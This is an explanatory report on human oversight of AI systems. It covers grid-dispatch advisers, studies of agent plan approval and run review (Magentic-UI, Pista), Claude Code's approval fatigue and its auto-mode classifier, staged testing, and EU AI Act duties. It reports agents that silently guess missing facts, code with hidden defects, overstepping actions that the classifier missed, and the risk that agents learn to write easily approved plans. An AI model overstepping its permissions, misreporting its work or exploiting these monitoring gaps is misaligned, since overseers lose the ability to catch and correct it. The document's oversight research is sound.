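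The least obvious failure occurs when the same model proposes the action and previews it. A language model that overlooks the effect on one power line when it drafts a plan will probably overlook it again when it describes the results. A proper simulator is better, unless the assistant has already used it to choose the action. Suppose an assistant tries 1,000 switching actions, all of which would actually leave a line at 100% of its limit, and the simulator's predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The assistant picks the action with the lowest predicted loading, which will be about 90%, because the most favourable of 1,000 random errors is typically more than three standard deviations from the average. A preview from the same simulator repeats the 90%, so the operator sees a safety margin of about 10 percentage points that is entirely simulator error.

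A second simulator whose errors are independent of the first's would put that action at around 100%, and the disagreement would alert the operator. Adding a second program does not guarantee this independence, because two simulators that read the same wrong line limit from the same database will give the same wrong answer.

Some errors will get past every check, so operators should take reversible steps where possible. *Grid-Agent* (2025) describes AI agents that try a plan in a simulated grid, look for new problems elsewhere, and undo the plan if it made matters worse. This is useful, but nobody can undo a cascade of failures on a real grid. A dispatcher can, however, carry out the reversible part of a plan first and use it to test the model. In the three-line example, the dispatcher would cut the transfer to 240 MW while all the lines are still in service. The model predicts that the flow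 on the second line will fall from 120 to 96 MW. If the meter shows 110 MW, the lines don't share power as the model assumes, and the dispatcher can find out why before opening a line.

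## Can people check an AI agent's plan before approving it?

The dispatcher who cuts the transfer before opening a line is checking a short plan for a grid that engineers can model. An AI agent that works on a computer may take dozens of actions to meet one request, such as opening web pages, running commands, editing files and sending messages. People have no equivalent of a power-flow equation to predict what most of these actions will do. The person who approves the agent's plan is doing an operator's job, often without an operator's training, and may be busy with something else.

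Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe further ways that overseeing an agent differs from judging a single recommendation. Users have to pursue their own goal while granting permissions, judging accuracy and foreseeing side effects. The agent produces reasoning, commands and results faster than anyone can review them. Developers build agents to handle unfamiliar tasks, so nobody can list and test every possible sequence of actions in advance.

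### Magentic-UI and the price of an aquarium ticket

A person can approve the agent's plan before work starts, confirm individual risky steps, watch the agent live, or review the result afterwards. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that the developers also set limits before the agent began. One such limit might be denying the agent access to a live database.

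Magentic-UI, a research prototype from Microsoft, combines all four arrangements. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had people use it to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets. The family had two adults and children aged five and two, and would visit four times a year.

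The agent first writes a plan, such as finding the day and pass prices and comparing them. The user can edit the plan, for example to make the agent use the aquarium's own website. Once the user accepts the plan, the agent works in a browser that the user can watch and take over. It asks permission before any action it can't reverse, such as a payment. Finally, it gives an answer and a summary, with screenshots and a record of its steps.

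*Magentic-UI* (2025) gives several reasons for users and the agent to plan together. Users may know things about the task that the agent doesn't, or may be better at planning it. An agreed plan should also let users monitor the work less closely. That benefit depends on the plan settling the important decisions, which the plan in the aquarium task evidently didn't do.

Twelve employees of a large technology firm ran this task and two others. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at the aquarium question gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of those six users noticed, but none of them then worked out the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price, and only two users noticed that assumption. A plan that said "find the day prices" would have looked sensible in every attempt.

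### What approving a plan achieves

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, had 48 people supervise agents on live websites under four strategies. The strategies differed in how they divided the work between person and agent, and in how closely the person stayed engaged. Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies, but these strategies did not improve people's success at intervening in visible problematic actions as much. No strategy did best on every rating.

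The researchers conclude that more involvement does not by itself make oversight effective. People also have to recognise in time when their judgement is needed. What happened at the aquarium fits this conclusion. Agreeing on a plan can prevent a misunderstanding about the goal, but it gives no warning when the agent later fills a gap with a guess.

Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do. A better plan display could therefore lead them to watch the execution less closely.

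### Reviewing a finished run

A good record of an agent's run should reveal errors that arise during execution, but people can still miss them. In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave twelve people three kinds of summary of finished runs. People identified 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text linked to its evidence, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions. Each design was tested on different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. The participants' comments are more informative. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the process had looked reasonable.

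The team then added the checklist and assumptions to Magentic-UI's record and tested the new version with twelve new people. Each person judged eight finished runs, half with the standard record and half with the new one. The agent's answer was wrong in half the runs. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and averages in the paper.

| | Standard record | With checklist and assumptions |
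|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 24) | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong answers rejected (of 24) | 13 | 13 |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The hit rate rose from 92% to 100%, while the correct rejection rate stayed at 54%. People found errors faster but didn't find more of them, and they were more confident when they missed one. The researchers suspect that the green ticks beside completed requirements misled people. The ticks were based on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly believed it had met still got a tick. The students' adviser that left out the rain had the same weakness. With only twelve people, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement, but it gives no reason to expect a large one.

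Programmers have an advantage because they can run the agent's work and see whether it fails. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how much this helps. Thirty-six people completed programming tasks with an agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly failed its checks, and sometimes had a defect the checks missed. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident. Some made only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the defect but misread it.

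In earlier interviews for the same project, one person said that discovering an AI system had cited an article that didn't exist "snapped me out of it". People seem to start checking when they notice a failure, which leaves them poorly prepared to catch an agent's less visible failures.

### Taking part step by step

One response is to involve the person while the agent is working. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) built Pista, an agent for Microsoft Excel. The team is mostly from the University of Southern California, with one member from Microsoft. Pista pauses when it changes data or formulas, or makes a decision that affects later steps, and it groups smaller operations together. At each pause, users see the formula, the cells involved and an explanation. They can ask questions or change just that step.

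Sixteen people, mostly graduate students, each completed one financial task with Pista and one with an agent that made all its changes at once and then summarised them. With Pista, they explained more fully what the agent had done and felt more in control. Their corrections were also shorter, averaging 13 words instead of 28, because they could point to one step without restating the whole task.

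Sabouri and colleagues conclude that taking part exposed errors which a later review would have missed. Participants agreed, and one said the result would have been zero if they hadn't gone back to a discrepancy Pista had flagged. But sessions with Pista turned up an average of only 2.12 issues, compared with 1.75 without it, and the count includes issues that the tool itself detected. The finished spreadsheets were hardly better, with 53% of the subtasks complete compared with 50%. One participant trusted Pista more and so felt less need to be thorough. The study provides good evidence that people understood the work better, but only weak evidence that they got it right more often.

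### Approval fatigue

Asking people to take part also uses up their attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Claude Code, the company's programming agent, used to ask permission by default before running commands or changing files, and users accepted 93% of these requests. Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. But when Claude presented a whole plan, users rejected it 39% of the time.

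A 97% approval rate doesn't prove that anyone is careless. If nearly all the commands are harmless, an attentive user will approve nearly all of them. To measure attention, someone has to plant a command that the user should reject. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on a coding task in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic also ran the commands past an automated classifier, which decides whether to block an action. The published totals give this breakdown:

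| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers rejected 13.6% of the commands that should have been rejected, and the classifier rejected 89%. Requiring both to approve would have raised the rate to only 89.6%, because the testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed.

Anthropic makes the product and published these figures to support a change to it. The testers also had nothing at stake because the code wasn't theirs, so a developer guarding a live database would presumably do better. It is harder to dismiss the drop in the share of dangerous commands testers caught, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests. Some of that drop may be because people who click quickly are more likely to reach fifty requests, but fatigue is the obvious explanation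 for the rest.

In August 2026, Anthropic made the classifier the default for new sessions on most of its Claude Code plans. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decisions. In an earlier test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. According to Anthropic, in the cases it missed, it usually detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up old branches" may not mean the copies on a shared server. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

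### How often should an agent stop?

Users may push back on plans more than on commands because they know what they want done but may not know whether a command is safe. Some of the 39% will also be requests for a different approach rather than caught errors. The Pista study also suggests that people are better placed to judge decisions about what they want. People found its pauses useful, and these came at decisions about the user's own spreadsheet. The sessions were also short and had a single task, unlike an afternoon of repeated requests to approve shell commands.

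Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, treat the timing as a scheduling problem. If users check only at the end, one early error can force a complete restart. If they confirm every step, the checking itself becomes tedious. An invented example, simpler than their model, shows the trade-off. Suppose a task has N steps that take t minutes each, and each step has a probability p of going wrong. The user checks after every n steps, which takes c minutes, and the agent repeats the whole block if the check finds an error. The expected time is

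(N / n) × (n × t + c) / (1 − p)ⁿ

If a task has 20 one-minute steps, each with a 5% chance of error, and each check takes one minute, the task takes about 42 minutes on average when every step is checked, 59 when only the end is checked, and 31 when every fourth step is checked. In the researchers' experiment with 48 people, confirming at intermediate points cut the average completion time by 13.5% compared with confirming at the end, and 39 people preferred it.

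The formula assumes that every check catches every error, but the tests with silent defects and planted commands contradict this. It also accounts only for time. An agent about to delete a customer's records should stop for approval regardless of the schedule. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) argues that payments, deletions, credentials, permission changes and outside messages don't all need the same oversight, but that designers should explicitly assign each a level. HiveMQ's *Set Human Oversight*, the documentation for an industrial data platform, describes three such levels, called "autonomy lanes". Unless somebody configures them, a new agent executes every action immediately, without asking for approval.

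In *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents*, Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran a study at Apple in which a researcher played the part of a web-browsing agent for 20 users. Some runs went normally, while others included errors or risky actions. Users' needs varied by person and by situation, which is evidence against a fixed rule for all of them.

Experience also changes how people oversee an agent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises an Anthropic study of how people use Claude Code. Experienced users more often let it proceed without approval, but they also interrupted it more often when something seemed unusual. This shift from approving actions to supervising them may be a sensible use of attention, although a count of interruptions doesn't show whether they came at the right moments.

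### Do overseers lose the skills they need?

Supervisors can interrupt well only while they still understand the work. Mitchell and colleagues argue that present agent designs erode this understanding, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who delegate a task get less practice at looking for evidence and weighing alternatives. Their skill fades, and newcomers may never acquire it. Supervisors then approve output more readily, based on whether it is fluent or cites sources. If developers train agents on those approvals as a sign of success, agents may learn to write plans that are easy to approve. The argument extends what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation, that operators become less prepared to take over as machines do more of the work.

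Much of the supporting evidence comes from related activities. This includes a small body of work on brain activity in people who write essays with AI, a task quite different from supervising an agent. Developers' own reports of losing touch with the code they review are more relevant. The last step, in which agents learn from careless approvals, is a plausible risk that the paper labels "potential".

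Some of the proposed remedies are for developers. An agent could ask users to record their own view before it shows its recommendation. It could also group related changes into one batch for review, and leave any check that needs no judgement to software. Other remedies are for employers, who would schedule breaks, rotate staff, and have people regularly do the task without AI. They would also stop rewarding people for how much work they approve, and give the job of approving to people who do not benefit from approval.

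Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, as Anthropic did in its experiment. An organisation that did this routinely would know its reviewers' correct rejection rate without waiting for a real failure. It would also be monitoring its staff closely, and reviewers might learn to spot little beyond the planted errors. The paper acknowledges the risks of surveillance and of people trying to score well instead of reviewing well.

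Mitchell and colleagues argue against assuming that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent acts, and because agents are changing too fast for habits to settle. Experienced Claude Code users do seem to have adapted somewhat, but people who adapt over months can still tire within an afternoon.

The paper argues that better explanations and records would solve only part of the problem, because people need attention and skill to use an explanation and are losing both. The third Magentic-UI study supports this argument, since its better record did not change the correct rejection rate.

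A harder objection to answer is that alignment, meaning training AI systems to do what people intend, will make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues say that this relies on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that training on the approvals of worn-out reviewers could make matters worse. However, a critic only needs an automatic checker that outperforms a tired person, not a perfect agent, and Anthropic's figures suggest that such a checker already exists for individual commands.

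That is a good argument against asking people to approve every command. But a person is still needed, because Claude Code goes back to manual approval after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. That person then gets the difficult cases, with little recent practice and perhaps no idea of what led up to them. Bainbridge's irony applies more to them than to someone who had been approving every command, so there is still a case for regular practice even if constant approval isn't justified.

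### When something gets through

Some harmful actions will get past the plan, the preview and the reviewer. The simplest remedy is undo, which works when the system keeps the earlier version. Pista preserves the original sequence of steps whenever a user's change alters later ones, and 15 of the 16 participants used this feature. In a trial of an earlier version without it, five of eight people hesitated to make edits because they couldn't predict what else would change. Undo can therefore make people more willing to step in, as well as letting them repair mistakes. It doesn't work on a sent email or a leaked password, so an agent should hold such actions as drafts for as long as it can.

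Staged execution limits damage by applying a change to a small part of the system or data first. Suppose an agent has to convert 5,000 customer records and will corrupt 2% of them. If it converts 50 and stops, the chance that at least one is corrupt is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. With 150 records, the chance is about 95%. The first stage has to be large enough that it probably includes a corrupt record, and someone still has to find that record among the sound ones.

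If the harm is already done, the agent might be able to repair it. Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, collected 1,130 comparisons of recovery plans to learn what people want. The raters favoured fast, narrowly targeted plans, even when these were less thorough or did less to prevent long-term problems. Agreement between raters was only slightly better than chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The raters also didn't have to live with the results, whereas someone whose computer has been made part of a criminal network might later wish they had chosen a slower plan that wipes the disk.

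The researchers trained a small model on these judgements and used it to choose among ten recovery plans for each of 50 test situations. In one, an agent had posted a file of sensitive employee information in a public channel. It deleted the message, checked who still had access, shared the file in the right place and told the people concerned. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimate that judges would prefer the recoveries chosen this way to those of the unaided agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, 67% of the time. This is an improvement, but a preferred recovery isn't necessarily complete. Deleting a message, for example, doesn't help if colleagues have already read it.

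Agents also don't reliably start repairs on their own. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) tested whether agents that operate computers could return to an earlier state after an error. It counted a recovery as successful if the same later actions would then have the same results as before. Both commercial and open agents lacked the tendency and the ability to do this. Some misread the screen, and others lost track of what they had changed. For now, a person will often have to direct the repair and will need a list of lasting changes like the one in AgentTrace.

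Recovery can't begin until someone notices the harm. Li and colleagues assume that a separate detector has already flagged it. In the aquarium task, three of the six users whose agent had guessed a price never noticed, so an undo button would not have helped them.

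## What must be tested before operators rely on the system?

Before an organisation lets operators rely on a system, it needs to know how often they will notice the system's errors. Nobody can work this out from the design alone, so organisations usually test in stages, starting on paper and moving closer to real work as confidence grows.

### Five stages of testing

| Stage | What happens | What it can show | What it can't show |
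|---|---|---|---|
| Desk review | Operators go through the screens and some past cases at a table | Wrong terms, missing facts, steps that break a procedure | How people act under time pressure |
| Part-task trial | Operators do one job, such as judging advice on overloads, on a simple simulator | Hit and correct rejection rates for that job | The effect of other tasks and colleagues |
| Full simulation | Qualified crews handle whole scenarios in a replica control room | Workload, teamwork, recovery from failures | Habits that form over months |
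| Shadow running | The system processes live data, but nobody acts on its output | Accuracy and alarm rates on real data | How operators respond to the advice |
| Limited use | Operators use the system in one sector, or only in calm conditions | Real reliance with real consequences | Rare errors, and conditions outside the limits |

Desk review resembles early user research, except that operators now have a finished design to reject.

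Simulator trials can show that reasonable assumptions are wrong. In *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, Watkins, Grasso and colleagues describe two studies for the US nuclear regulator in which participants worked as reactor operators in a crew of three. The automation either waited for their consent or went ahead unless they objected. The second arrangement sped up responses in some tasks, but in some scenarios it increased workload, particularly in the less complex tasks, although one would expect it to be less work.

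These trials give up some realism for control. Real crews can reach a good outcome in many ways, which makes their results hard to compare. So in earlier studies at the same facility, a former licensed operator from the research team acted as senior operator to keep the sessions similar.

Duke's sepsis model ran in shadow mode for three months, and space agencies test software in a similar way. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) describes having a spacecraft's software choose actions without carrying them out. Operators of AEGIS, which selects targets for scientific instruments on Mars rovers, let it do more and more of the planning before they allowed it to act.

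Shadow running has two weaknesses besides the absence of operators' reactions. If the dispatcher chooses a different remedy from the system's, engineers can only estimate what the system's remedy would have done. And even if none of 3,000 recommendations is dangerous, the true rate of dangerous ones could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000 (at 95% confidence).

Limited use can test a system under conditions where its errors are less dangerous. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of two satellites that fly 50 km apart while their software works as if they were 1 km apart. A control room could start by using the system only for advice on reversible actions. It should also write down beforehand what would make it withdraw the system, because that decision is harder once people depend on the system.

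### Wrong advice, missing data and a blank screen

A trial has to include some wrong advice, which the MUFASA experiment with air traffic controllers did not, or it can't measure the correct rejection rate. The wrong advice should be advice the system could plausibly give. For example, a recommendation based on a forecast from before the storm tests whether operators check the forecast's age, whereas a recommendation to disconnect a whole city tests very little. Errors the system makes during shadow running can be used as wrong advice in later trials, so it makes sense to return to the simulator after that stage.

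Missing data need a separate test, because the system's advice may still be right without them. The test should measure whether the crew notices that the system is working from only 12 of its 14 meters, and whether they treat its advice with more care.

Tests should also include a complete failure of the AI system at a busy moment. The screen should go blank in one scenario and freeze in another, since a frozen screen can look as if it is still working. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) note in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that many air traffic organisations keep a basic backup with just enough functions to land every aircraft as soon as possible. A crew that has used the full system for two years may be slow on the backup, so this should be tested in a simulator first.

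Rare errors are the hardest to study. If 1 recommendation in 1,000 is wrong and an operator receives 50 in a shift, the operator will see a wrong one about every 20 shifts. Measuring how often operators reject wrong recommendations, to within 10 percentage points, takes roughly 100 wrong recommendations, or 2,000 shifts. Most experiments make errors common, which shortens the trial but keeps people unusually alert.

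One way to test whether operators reject wrong advice is to hide a single error in a long run of good advice and repeat the test with many operators. Each person provides only one clean result, because anyone who spots the error will be on guard afterwards. Even if 30 operators take part and all of them reject the wrong advice, the true rejection rate could still be as low as about 90%, and few organisations can spare 30 qualified operators. People also expect trouble in a simulator, so they will probably miss at least as large a share of wrong advice at work.

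### The nuclear model

Nuclear power has a detailed method for the full simulation stage. *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model (NUREG-0711, Revision 3)* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2012) sets out what staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) should look for when a company applies to build, license or modify a plant. One part is "integrated system validation", in which crews run the complete control room design, including its procedures, on a simulator.

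The simulator has to match the plant closely, down to noise, lighting and the delay before a reading appears. It must include screens that the scenarios don't need, because a neighbouring display can affect how people use the one under test. Participants should resemble the people who will run the plant, such as licensed operators, rather than engineers or trainers. The NRC also excludes members of the design organisation, people who took part in earlier evaluations, and crews picked for their ability. Operators who helped design a system are therefore the wrong people to validate it, which may be awkward in a small control room.

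Participants train until their performance stops improving, but they do not train on the test scenarios. The measures cover the plant's behaviour, the crew's main tasks, their situation awareness, their workload, and the effort of finding and arranging screens. Before the test, the applicant must label each measure as pass/fail or diagnostic and state its criterion. The criterion can come from an engineering requirement, the performance of an existing system, a range of earlier systems, or expert judgement. The applicant must resolve any problem that a pass/fail measure reveals before the design is accepted.

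Comparison with an existing system would be a good way to test an AI adviser. Crews with the adviser should do better than crews without it when the advice is right, and not much worse when it is wrong. A company that tested only with correct advice could approve a system that leaves its crews helpless when the advice is wrong.

The NRC also asks applicants to allow a margin for error and to document the test's limitations. One limitation it gives as an example is that a simulator has no conflict between productivity and safety. Simulator crews don't have to consider the money a real plant would lose in an unnecessary reactor shutdown.

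### Readiness levels for space systems

Space agencies have long used nine "technology readiness levels" to describe how mature a device is. Hobbs and colleagues at the US Air Force, NASA and other organisations argue that autonomous systems need a second scale, for trust, because people are handing authority over to them. High trust in a system with low readiness invites overconfidence, while a system with high readiness may go unused if trust in it is low.

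| Trust level | Who must find the system acceptable and understandable |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Its designer |
| 3–4 | A tester, at level 4 in varied conditions that could cause errors |
| 5 | An operator, in simulation |
| 6–7 | An operator, in a relevant environment and then in real operations |
| 8 | An operator, in varied conditions known to cause errors |
| 9 | The whole community of operators, in the same range of conditions |

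Operators must evaluate a system directly before it can move beyond level 5. The definition of level 5 already mentions an operator, so the boundary is slightly blurred, but engineers' opinions alone aren't enough to reach the upper half of the scale.

The order of the upper levels is questionable. Operators first use the system in real operations at level 7, but tests with operators don't have to include conditions known to cause errors until level 8. When an advisory system's mistakes are hard to spot, those conditions should be tested in the simulator before anyone relies on the system. The scale also assesses whether operators find the system acceptable and understandable, which is close to a trust rating and has the same weaknesses.

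### What European law asks

The EU AI Act places duties on "providers", who develop an AI system or sell it under their name, and "deployers", who use it. The duties that matter most to operators concern "high-risk" systems.

Article 13 requires providers to make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output. The instructions must cover its purpose, its accuracy, the known circumstances that could create risks, and the measures for human oversight. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. Those overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely.

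Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, and if they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider. Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically, and Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 12 lists the minimum contents of a log only for remote biometric identification, so a grid adviser's log could apparently comply without showing whether the dispatcher accepted the advice.

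None of these five articles applies to high-risk systems yet. In July 2026, the European Union amended the Act to postpone them from the original general application date of 2 August 2026, because the supporting standards and national authorities were late. The amendment did not change the wording of the articles.

| AI system | How the rules reach it | From |
|---|---|---|
| Safety component in the supply of electricity | Directly (Annex III of the Act) | 2 December 2027 |
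| Safety component of a medical device that needs outside assessment | Directly (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |
| Safety component in air traffic management | Through aviation rules, which must take the Act's requirements into account | When the European Commission adopts such rules |

A duty to support staff's "AI literacy" applies in December 2026, but the amended text doesn't require anyone to guarantee a particular level of it.

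Tools that enter service before the new dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, and their makers can keep selling the same model. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A control room that buys an adviser in early 2027 may therefore never have to meet Article 14 and would be wise to put the requirements in the contract.

The definition of a safety component is also open to dispute. The European Union has excluded AI that serves only purposes such as efficiency or convenience, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The seller of a system that advises grid dispatchers could claim that it only improves efficiency, since a wrong recommendation has no effect until a dispatcher accepts it. The evidence on automation bias counts against this claim, because dispatchers will accept some wrong recommendations.

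In aviation, which has its own regulatory route, the duty to take the Act into account covers the requirements for the system itself, including Articles 12 to 14, but not the deployer's duties in Article 26. EASA, the aviation regulator, set out its approach in a non-binding 2024 concept paper on Level 1 and Level 2 machine learning. Under this guidance, developers should establish which outputs need an explanation, how detailed it should be, and when the user can take it in. The explanation should be valid and help the user judge whether the output is appropriate. For human-AI teaming, systems should support a shared understanding of the situation. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on more detailed specifications.

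The students' adviser that left out the rain showed that validity alone is not enough. A test of explanations should therefore include cases where the calculation is wrong and count how many of those cases people reject.

### How would anyone prove that oversight works?

Articles 14 and 26 of the Act set out what overseers must be able to do and what support they need, so McClune (2026) overstates the case in the opinion column *AI's human in the loop means you* by complaining that nobody says exactly how to carry out or enforce human oversight. But the Act doesn't specify what share of wrong outputs overseers must catch, how much time they need for each output, or how many systems one person can watch. Anthropic's paid testers could reject any command they were shown but still approved most of the dangerous ones, a problem that a regulator inspecting only the controls would have missed.

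The European Commission is due to issue guidelines on these articles, and technical standards may add measurable criteria. Gaube and colleagues warn that compliance criteria are hard to put into practice, and that standard evaluation methods may not suit oversight that depends on the organisation as well as the interface. They define effective oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. This definition is sensible, but serious harm is so rare in air traffic control that nobody could measure the reduction directly. Testing oversight with planted errors in a simulator is more practical.

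One proposed template helps an organisation document who oversees what. It separates real-time oversight by operators, systemic oversight by people who study the system's record and can change the system, and compliance oversight by auditors. Worked examples cover four fields, including air traffic control. They tested whether the template was usable, not whether it leads to safer work. The air traffic control example is also partly forward-looking, because it includes software that recommends how to resolve conflicts.

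Suppose that software recommends turning a flight right by 15 degrees. The controller can:

- accept the turn
- modify it, for example to 20 degrees
- override it and use another solution
- seek verification from the pilot, a supervisor or ground staff
- disable the function and go back to manual procedures
- escalate the problem to technical support, or log it for later study

The choice depends on how serious the risk seems, how reliable the software has been lately, and how busy the controller is. The last three options take time, and an aircraft can't wait in the air while people discuss what to do. Disabling a function also affects other staff, and Gaube and colleagues list unclear responsibilities between controllers and supervisors among the ways oversight can fail. A full simulation can test whether a controller manages to switch the function off in time, and whether the supervisor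 and the next sector find out.

### Monitoring in service

In the same example, developers analyse which recommendations controllers accepted and rejected, and use the results to find faults and retrain the model. The override rate is the simplest measure, but it is ambiguous. If operators reject 50 of 1,000 recommendations, they may have caught 50 errors, or they may have rejected 50 good recommendations and accepted every error. A falling rate can mean that the system has improved or that operators have stopped checking.

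To tell these apart, experts have to judge a sample of the accepted recommendations as well as the rejected ones. Suppose they find that 30 of the 50 rejected recommendations were wrong, along with 2 in a random sample of 100 from the 950 accepted. That suggests operators accepted about 19 wrong recommendations in all, and so rejected 30 of the 49 wrong ones, or 61%. With only 2 errors in the sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 31% to 93%, so the experts would need to review many more accepted recommendations. Accepted recommendations also need checking before they are used for retraining, because a model trained as though they were all correct will learn the errors too.

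An update that reduces a system's errors can also make the system more dangerous for a while. Suppose the old version gets 50 of 1,000 recorded cases wrong and the new one gets 30 wrong, having corrected 40 errors and introduced 20. Operators have learned to trust the system in those 20 cases because the old version got them right, and their training describes the old weaknesses. Developers should therefore run both versions on the same cases and list every new error, and operators should practise on that list before the update goes live. Gaube and colleagues report that changes to air traffic systems often have to run in simulation for several weeks without an incident before they are introduced. This is a sound precaution against crashes and obvious faults, but a few weeks may not include any of the 20 cases.

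Operators' skill also needs monitoring. Gaube and colleagues cite a 2025 study of colonoscopy in Poland by Budzyń and colleagues. In examinations done without AI, doctors found precancerous growths about 28% of the time before their centres introduced AI and about 22% of the time afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients may explain part of the fall, but it is a warning that experts can lose skill within months.

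Control rooms can schedule periods of work without the AI system and time the crews. An hour of manual work in a quiet period keeps crews in practice on routine steps. That hour won't include a storm, a tripped line and a failed forecast all at once, so crews have to practise that combination in the simulator with the AI system switched off.
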